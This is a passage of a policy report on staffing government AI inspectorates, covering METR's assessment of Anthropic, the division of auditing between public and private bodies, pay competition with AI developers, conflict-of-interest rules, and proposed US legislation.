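Finally, the engineers have to help defend the findings. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company's outside technical experts can also examine the Commission's evidence, so the Commission needs people who can answer them. If each investigation took six people full-time, the two investigations would occupy a sixth of the enforcement staff. The Commission would also have to deal with the answers from about 30 other companies.

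These cases suit the Office, since its technical staff are strongest in cyber-security. But they would give those staff little practice in auditing a training run, because neither case depends on how much compute the company used. The Office could provide that practice by selecting a few of the notifications it already receives from developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ operations. It could then demand the logs under Article 91 and check the declared totals with help from the panel's experts on measuring compute. It would not need the right to enter a datacenter, and it would find out how many of its staff can do such an audit.

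## Private and non-profit evaluators working for or alongside governments

Before it audits a training run itself, the AI Office can get advice from people who have studied a frontier developer's internal records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives the Office technical help and is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff see data that an auditor would want. The results suggest how far a state can rely on experts it doesn't employ.

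### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. That is about 28 weeks of one person's time, roughly as long as an IAEA recruit spends on the introductory course.

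METR reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An outsider who sees only product launches would miss a model that was already helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

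The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

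Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

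An estimate that could be as low as 1.1 does not prove much by itself, so METR's conclusion also depends on other evidence from inside the company, little of which is public.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

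Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, since someone who worries about the pace of AI research should not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also suit the company commercially, and readers can't tell which passages it removed for which purpose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

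Anthropic controlled the inquiry as well as the published text. It could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. An inspector would probably mind this more than the redactions, because METR never saw enough to reach a conclusion about the split.

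METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why access to private records is still useful. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known that the figure was so close to two. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

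### What a state inspector could have done

An inspector with legal powers could have finished the compute check. The AI Office, for example, can demand the figures under Article 91. The inspector could compare them with the cluster's scheduling logs, question the staff who assign the machines, and ask to test an unreleased model if the records left doubts.

The public might not have learned much more, since officials also have to protect trade secrets. But a government can show the full evidence to a second team, a minister or a closed session of a parliamentary committee. Someone other than METR and Anthropic would then check METR's reasoning.

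Even with legal powers, officials would have needed to know which records to request and how to interpret them. METR's staff knew what to ask for, and Anthropic's researchers spent time explaining the records. An official who requested "all data on research productivity" might have received thousands of files and missed the date a model went into internal use. The Office could demand the records and then ask METR to interpret them, but it would first have to settle what METR's confidentiality promises to Anthropic allow.

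The arrangement has since become more permanent. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners and says it cannot veto their findings. But unlike a bank, which cannot redact an examiner's report to the regulator, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

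METR has about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), so this one team takes up about a sixth of its staff. Similar teams at five developers would need 30 people. METR describes itself as "woefully under-resourced" for what companies and governments ask of it, in a statement quoted in *The situation we are in*. A state that borrows METR's staff competes with developers and other governments for a very small number of people.

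### Which audits the state should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide auditing between public and private bodies, based on a comparison of nine auditing systems, from nuclear cyber-security to company accounts. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing under four conditions: the information is sensitive, checking a claim is expensive, the risk is poorly understood, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. A market with few companies also favours public auditors, because there are fewer audits to do. Private auditors do most of the auditing where there are many products and tests are standard, as with radio devices.

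The first step is therefore to ask how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. If not, it can go to whoever has the staff and skills to do it efficiently. The table applies this to AI. Stein and colleagues recommend the first four rows, and the last two extend their criteria to compute inspection.

| Audit | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
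| Tests with access to a model's internals | Public staff, with appointed experts | Secret, uncertain and hard to check |
| Tests through the ordinary interface | Private evaluators under public oversight | Needs less sensitive information |
| A developer's management and risk procedures | Private auditors under public oversight | Similar audits exist in other industries |
| Security against theft | Private auditors under public oversight | Established profession |
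| Compute used in a training run | Public staff | Needs secret logs and a disputed judgement |
| Serial numbers of chips | Private inspectors, with public spot checks | Many sites and a standard procedure |

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for auditing. They describe how governments have divided such work but do not directly measure how well each system performs, so the divisions they describe may include some of those governments' mistakes.

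At Anthropic, the division of work is nearly the reverse of this proposal. METR, a private body, examined some of the company's most secret records on one of the least understood risks, while CAISI and the British institute mostly test models. METR did this work because it had the staff and Anthropic trusted them. A government that wants to take it over would need comparable staff and the same trust, or would have to compel access.

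### Criteria and licences for evaluators

The EU has begun to define who counts as a qualified outsider. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, experts on the scientific panel must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work accurately and objectively. Anyone the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 must meet the same criteria.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to hire independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without one. This exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

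The security requirement matters in practice, even for a small organisation. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run public models at METR's expense. Other attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

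Licensing would go further than criteria, because a public body would approve each auditor and could withdraw the approval. Under the AI Act, national authorities already approve private "notified bodies" to assess some high-risk products before sale, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. In California, Senate Bill 813 of 2025 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits over harm. It did not pass that year. California did pass Senate Bill 53, on frontier model safety, but lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside audits by the time of the final vote.

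Anthropic and other companies have voluntarily pledged, in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out its conditions for evaluators: they should have expertise, hold no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially. Anthropic uses METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them.

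### Who pays the auditor

Donors fund METR's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but does accept free use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

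Gyges argues that this does not make METR independent, since model use is worth money and some of METR's funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the assessment at Anthropic, the company offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. An accounting firm would face stricter rules on all of these matters.

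METR's published judgements suggest that it does not simply say what Anthropic wants. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. But the company could have ended the relationship, and METR acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

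An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how honestly they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) arranged for a random half of the factories to get auditors by lottery, with a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because it requires a second group of competent people who do not work for the auditor.

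### Boeing's delegated engineers

Stein and colleagues class aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in auditing. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it has run into trouble doing so. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

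Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans to certify it were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on those of its own employees who acted for the FAA.

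An investigation by the House transportation committee (2020) found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour. Better staffing alone would not have been enough to prevent this, because the specialists had already seen the problem but lacked the authority to act on it.

Other officials defended delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress also kept the system, but it required the FAA to approve individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf and authorised money for more specialists.

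The comparison with METR is imperfect because the engineers at Boeing worked for the company under review. A developer's safety team writing a risk report for a regulator would be a closer match. But a government that relies on an outside auditor can end up in the FAA's position if nobody on its staff can tell what the auditor missed. An official reading METR's assessment should be able to ask why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and what the abandoned compute check would have shown. Asking such questions takes far fewer people than doing the assessment, but they need much the same training.

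### The case for private auditors

Supporters of private auditing accept that the state needs experts but think it should use them differently. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to meet them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. They could pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for new legislation. A small public staff would test the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

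This is a good answer to slow hiring, a problem at both the AI Office and the NRC. Its weakness is that companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so it works only if public staff can measure the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet do this for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check. A licence to audit it would therefore show little more than that the state trusts the auditor's opinion.

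A government can check a private firm's compute figures more easily than its assessment of loss-of-control risk, because a government engineer can repeat a sample of the calculations. A state could therefore fairly soon license private firms to count chips and prepare the figures for training-run audits, provided that it chose which firm inspected each developer and kept a few engineers on staff who had done such audits. For loss-of-control risk, it would do better to have its own staff work alongside METR's, with a legal right to see whatever METR sees.

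## Competition with AI companies for the same specialists

A government that wants engineers who can question METR's findings, or audit a training run themselves, has to recruit from a small group of people whom AI companies also want. OpenAI's London office spent an average of about £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The UK AI Security Institute, also in London, pays its engineers at most £145,000, about a sixteenth as much. But OpenAI's spending on staff is mostly in shares, and an inspectorate can hire most of the skills it needs for far less.

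### What governments pay

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists five pay levels, starting at £65,000. The top level pays £145,000, and only senior leaders earn more. This combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which the institute uses to nearly double specialists' base pay. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600 at this level, into a pension.

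The £145,000 ceiling already appeared in an advertisement from about April 2025, JobLeads' *Research Engineer*. Since then, the base salary has risen by £5,835 and the institute has cut the allowance by the same amount.

These are high salaries for British public research. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job leading a security team, paying £70,179 to £85,000. The European Commission's AI Office pays less than the British institute. Transformer found that the office's 2025 job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff also get a tax advantage.

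In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the dollar value of £145,000. The scale for senior executives went up to $250,600, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a plan for hiring more AI experts from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with special approval, but salary and bonus together normally can't exceed $250,600.

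### What companies pay

Government salaries are not far below those at AI employers other than the frontier developers. MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* analysed 7,492 American job advertisements from autumn 2026 and found a median salary of $205,000 for machine-learning engineers. Jobs with "AI" in the title that asked for ten or more years' experience had a median of $198,925.

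Frontier developers pay more than governments, but not vastly more. American employers have to declare the salary of anyone they hire on an H-1B skilled-worker visa. McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* found that the salaries in Anthropic's filings since the start of 2025 averaged about $264,000. Only five of its 2026 filings listed a salary above $1 million, and the highest at OpenAI was $685,000.

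The filings leave out shares, which make up most of the difference. OpenAI's London staff received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average of about £2.3 million was up from £1.1 million the year before. It overstates what an ordinary engineer earns, because pay within the office is very unequal and AI researchers get the most, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). But the office also employs sales and government-affairs staff, who probably pull the average down.

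Anthropic spends over $100,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is over $1.2 million a year, more than four times the average salary in its visa filings, so most of it is probably paid in shares.

| Who is paid | Date | Yearly amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, advertised posts | 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 | Salary |
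| AI Security Institute, technical staff | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (up to about $195,000) | Salary and allowance, not pension |
| US officials, ordinary scale | 2025 | Up to $195,200 | Salary |
| US officials, top executive scale | 2025 | Up to $250,600 | Salary, bonuses and awards |
| Machine-learning engineers, all US employers | Autumn 2026 | Median $205,000 | Advertised salary |
| Anthropic staff on H-1B visas | 2025–26 | Average about $264,000 | Salary |
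| Software engineers at AI companies | Probably 2025 | Median over $500,000 | Probably salary, bonus and shares |
| All Anthropic staff | November 2026 | Average over $1.2 million | Staff costs, probably including shares |
| OpenAI's London staff | 2025 | Average about £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) | Staff costs, mostly salaries and shares |

The America First Policy Institute's median of $500,000 comes from a website where employees report their own pay. An engineer who has kept large training runs going probably earns between that and Anthropic's average of $1.2 million, or two to five times the maximum US federal salary.

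The most publicized offers are much larger. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and one may have reached $1.5 billion. An inspectorate doesn't need to match these offers, because its staff must be able to tell whether a training log is genuine but don't need to be able to invent the next model.

### Datacenter and hardware engineers

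Pay is a much smaller problem for the rest of an inspection team. MobiusEngine Jobs' *What open jobs pay, by field and level* (2026) gives advertised American salaries on 30 November 2026:

| Field | Median | Top quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | $195,000 | $240,000 |
| Cyber-security | $165,000 | $215,000 |
| IT and infrastructure | $128,281 | $167,494 |
| Engineering other than software | $122,000 | $162,500 |
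| Law and compliance | $109,491 | $152,500 |
| Finance and accounting | $67,500 | $110,000 |

The ordinary federal pay scale could match at least three-quarters of the advertised salaries in the last four fields. But these categories are broad. "Engineering other than software" includes designers of both bridges and cooling plants, and datacenter specialists probably earn more than the median during a building boom, as Crusoe's 30% wage increase at Abilene suggests.

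Chip designers are an exception. The America First Policy Institute cites a report that more than 80% of NVIDIA's staff have become millionaires. But an inspector doesn't need to have designed an accelerator to tell a working one from a replica. Someone who has installed and repaired servers for a cloud company could do this, and would probably earn close to the figures for IT and infrastructure.

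So a government needs exceptional pay for only one of the seven skills, large-scale machine-learning engineering, and perhaps for its best security staff. That keeps the total cost manageable, but it may cause resentment, since an electrical engineer earning $130,000 would be travelling with a colleague who earns several times as much.

### Who has left, and where they went

In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, carried endorsements from the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a former research director, Yarin Gal.

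In December 2023, Irving agreed to leave Google DeepMind for the institute, and he started work there in April 2024. He announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, after the institute tested Mythos in April 2026. He said he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit there to research alignment. He would stay on as an adviser to the institute. The institute has not said when or why Gal left. The University of Oxford's page *Yarin Gal* lists him as an associate professor and head of a machine-learning research group.

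Neither of the two senior researchers seems to have left for a frontier developer. This is mildly encouraging, but their choices are weak evidence of how younger engineers would respond to an offer of company shares.

The institute has also changed directors twice. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete now has the job. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one of them dismissed by the White House. Politics and ordinary civil service moves seem to have contributed to these changes at least as much as pay.

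The British institute and the AI Office have also recruited from each other, which helps one government but weakens another. If several countries set up inspectorates at once, they could spend their first year or two hiring the same few dozen people from each other.

None of the three bodies seems to publish a turnover rate, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers typically stay for two years or five, which greatly affects how many an inspectorate must hire. The bodies could easily publish how many technical staff join and leave each year, and where the leavers go.

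### Why people accept lower pay

Many of the institute's staff turned down or gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

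Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Two years later he still gave influence as a main attraction of working there. In his first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He had expected to give up most of his technical safety work by leaving a company, but found far more of it to do outside than he had thought.

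The institute also offers access to unreleased models and lets staff publish some of their work. But The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their models. An inspectorate with legal powers could let its engineers examine several developers' training runs, which nobody at a single company can do. Some engineers might give up a good deal of pay for that access.

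But an auditor would have less freedom than Irving, who could choose research problems and talk about them publicly. Auditors spend weeks checking someone else's records by a fixed procedure, can rarely publish anything, and may have to defend a finding against a company's lawyers. Some people who would give up $1 million a year to study how AI might go wrong will not give it up to work as auditors.

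The British institute is the best evidence of how far a sense of mission can help a government recruit technical staff. Over three years it hired about a hundred of them, from intelligence agencies and universities as well as companies, at a fraction of company pay. This shows that one well-connected government body in London can fill that many research posts, but nobody has shown that ten countries could do so at once, or that one country could recruit auditors the same way.

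The US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for one or two years, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for cohorts of 1,000. This suggests that many people are at least curious, but filling in a form takes little effort, and few of them are likely to have worked on a frontier training run.

### Shares and later jobs

An engineer who joins an inspectorate from OpenAI or Anthropic will probably own shares in the company. American officials generally have to sell shares that their work could affect, and the America First Policy Institute lists this among the reasons experts stay away. Selling can mean giving up large gains. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching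 $900 billion by May 2026.

A government can't compensate people for gains like that, but it can make selling less costly. American law lets federal officials who have to sell their shares postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into approved funds. Other countries could copy this cheaply. Letting inspectors keep their shares and not inspect that company would cost even less, but it would not work well, because a finding against a competitor could raise the value of those shares.

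The other worry is where inspectors can work after they leave. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they examined. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, but it would be more restrictive in a field with so few employers. An engineer who had audited three developers could be shut out of most of the best jobs for a year. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that officials seem to give up raises to avoid such restrictions, which suggests that the rule would also deter some recruits.

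The inspectorate could pay its former engineers during that year. At the British institute's top rate, this would cost £145,000 a person, increasing the cost of a two-year appointment by half and of a six-year one by a sixth. The expense seems justified for engineers who have seen a developer's training logs. Electricians and accountants, who can find work in many other industries, probably need only a ban on working for the companies they inspected.

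### Matt Clifford's two posts

British MPs have argued about one conflict of this kind. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. According to the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic. After assessing the conflict, they agreed in August that he could hold both posts if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

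Clifford's new job representing Anthropic to governments outside North America became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, though he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

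ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, so Clifford was chairing one of his new employer's customers. ARIA and Anthropic both said he had no part in those dealings, and nobody has alleged that he did anything wrong.

Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. In reply, McDonald set out tighter rules for the last two months, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and promised to review the department's procedures, but did not answer this question.

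Inspectors should have to report any job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and stop inspecting until the talks end. The chair of a research agency can step out of discussions about one supplier because most of the agency's business doesn't involve it. But an inspector who is negotiating a job with one of five developers has very little work left that doesn't affect that company or its rivals. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team suggests that such talks will be common.

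### What each remedy would cost

The British institute and the American bank regulators have tried special pay, which narrows the pay gap with AI companies but doesn't close it. Paying 20 engineers $500,000 each instead of $195,200 would cost an extra $6.1 million a year. That is a lot compared with the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress each year, but very little for a national government.

The obstacle to higher pay is mostly legal and political, since few ministers want to defend paying an engineer more than they earn themselves. In the United States, the government's personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the usual maximum. The Pentagon can also hire a limited number of highly qualified experts outside the normal rules. The America First Policy Institute wants to let the heads of other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms, which would be enough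 for a first audit team.

**Fixed terms** cost nothing extra at first and suit people who want to work in government for only a few years, but the British institute's 24-month term is too short for inspectors. If an engineer needs a year to qualify, doubling the term to four years increases their fully qualified work from one year to three. A bonus for completing the fourth year would probably be cheaper than training a replacement.

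**Secondments.** The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* role is open to civil servants on loan and to staff seconded from other public bodies. American agencies can borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with the home institution. The Pentagon has a separate scheme for borrowing staff from companies. Universities and national laboratories are good sources of secondees, especially teachers and hardware specialists. Engineers on loan from a developer could help to write a syllabus, but they should not work on inspections because they have a conflict of interest.

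The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. It suggests starting at the Pentagon with $100 million for pay and security clearances. At the top of the ordinary federal scale, 130 days' pay is about $98,000, so $100 million would pay roughly 1,000 people, not counting the cost of clearances.

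Nobody has tried this approach for AI, though UNMOVIC's roster worked in much the same way. The approach would suit datacenter engineers, accountants and academics better than training-run auditors, most of whom would have to come from the developers.

The US government announced a fellowship program, the US Tech Force, in December 2025, with teams of 30 to 40 fellows at most large agencies. The agencies pay the salaries. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to provide $50 million to cover a third of them, which implies a salary of about $150,000 for each of 1,000 fellows. Fellowships are a good way to find young engineers who turn out to like public work, but they won't supply many people with experience of large clusters. To keep the best fellows, an inspectorate would have to offer them permanent jobs before their terms ended.

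**Training people from nearby fields** is the only remedy here that increases the number of qualified people, and governments have barely started on it. The British institute's advertisement for research engineers lists experience with large-scale computing, including distributed training (spreading one training run over many machines), as desirable, though it would be close to essential for an auditor.

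The obvious recruits are engineers who run public supercomputers or ordinary cloud services. They already know how machines fail and how people keep logs, and most earn salaries that a government can match. They would need to learn how a frontier training run differs by practising on a large cluster with somebody who has run one. At IFP's rate per post, a year of training costs $351,000 per engineer, excluding computing. The IAEA has trained engineers from the nuclear industry this way for decades, but nobody has done it for auditing AI training runs.

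AI companies may hire an inspectorate's recruits as soon as they finish training. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators lost more staff during booms, and learning to audit a frontier training run makes an engineer more valuable to the companies that do them. An inspectorate could ask recruits to repay part of the cost of their training if they leave early, but it would still do better to plan for some losses and train more people than it needs.

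**Levies on industry.** American nuclear operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, and banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A similar levy could work for AI, and the sums would be small for the companies. OpenAI's London office spent £258 million on its staff in 2025, nearly four times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. A levy of 5% of that staff spending would raise about £13 million, enough to pay 77 engineers at the institute's top rate, including pensions.

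Parliament or Congress would have to set the levy by a formula, so that a developer could not threaten to withhold money during a dispute. It would also have to let the inspectorate spend the money on higher salaries. Even the FDIC, which gets its money from banks and sets its own pay, has struggled to fill its posts in New York. An inspectorate with a levy but an ordinary civil service pay scale would find hiring even harder.

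## How many inspectors would be needed, and how long training them would take

Higher pay would help a government compete for engineers, but the total cost depends on how many inspectors it needs. A rough estimate for the United States, home to many of the leading developers, is 200 people, including support staff. Building that force would probably take four to six years, but several bills in Congress would allow 18 months or less.

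### Bills that would send evaluators into AI companies

Three members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released draft text for the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious proposals but identifies its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

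The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the inputs used to build them. Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI would need auditors as well as evaluators. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office that announced the plan in November, gives no number for either.

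Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (dated 3 December by Targeted News Service) would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. His bill and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both leave the testing to private verification organisations.

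Even with private testing, the government would still have a lot of technical work to do, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act shows (Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applicants would submit their methods and their staff's technical qualifications, so the new office would need staff who could judge an audit plan.

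A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, but would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic, so officials who did not already know the company could hardly build their own case in 45 days and would have to rely on the verifier's.

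*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, notes that the text creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. The new office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. If it hired as slowly as the NRC, which takes 148 days on average, its first recruits would have about a month left to work on them. The same critique reports that CAISI had recently lost Paul Christiano, its best-known technical expert.

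Jay Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the Commerce Department appoint up to 15 technical experts on pay as high as the vice president's salary. But it gives CAISI no regulatory power, and it bars the government from regulating a company with information that the company gave CAISI, so an engineer could not use what they learned in a voluntary test in an inspection. CAISI's legal basis would also expire after five years.

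A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run compulsory tests of the most powerful AI models before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A study as long as METR's would just about fit into that wait if the evaluators were already in place when the wait began.

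David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and people often fear that big companies will welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Eight resident evaluators would cost about $3.6 million a year at IFP's rates, which is trivial for a frontier developer but 7% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million. A law can avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. The July FRONTIER text, for instance, requires continuous verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

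The charge is stronger when applied to staff. If most people who understand a frontier training run have worked for the same few developers, former employees of those developers will write the inspectorate's procedures, and they may treat whatever their old employer did as normal.

### Government staff or licensed firms

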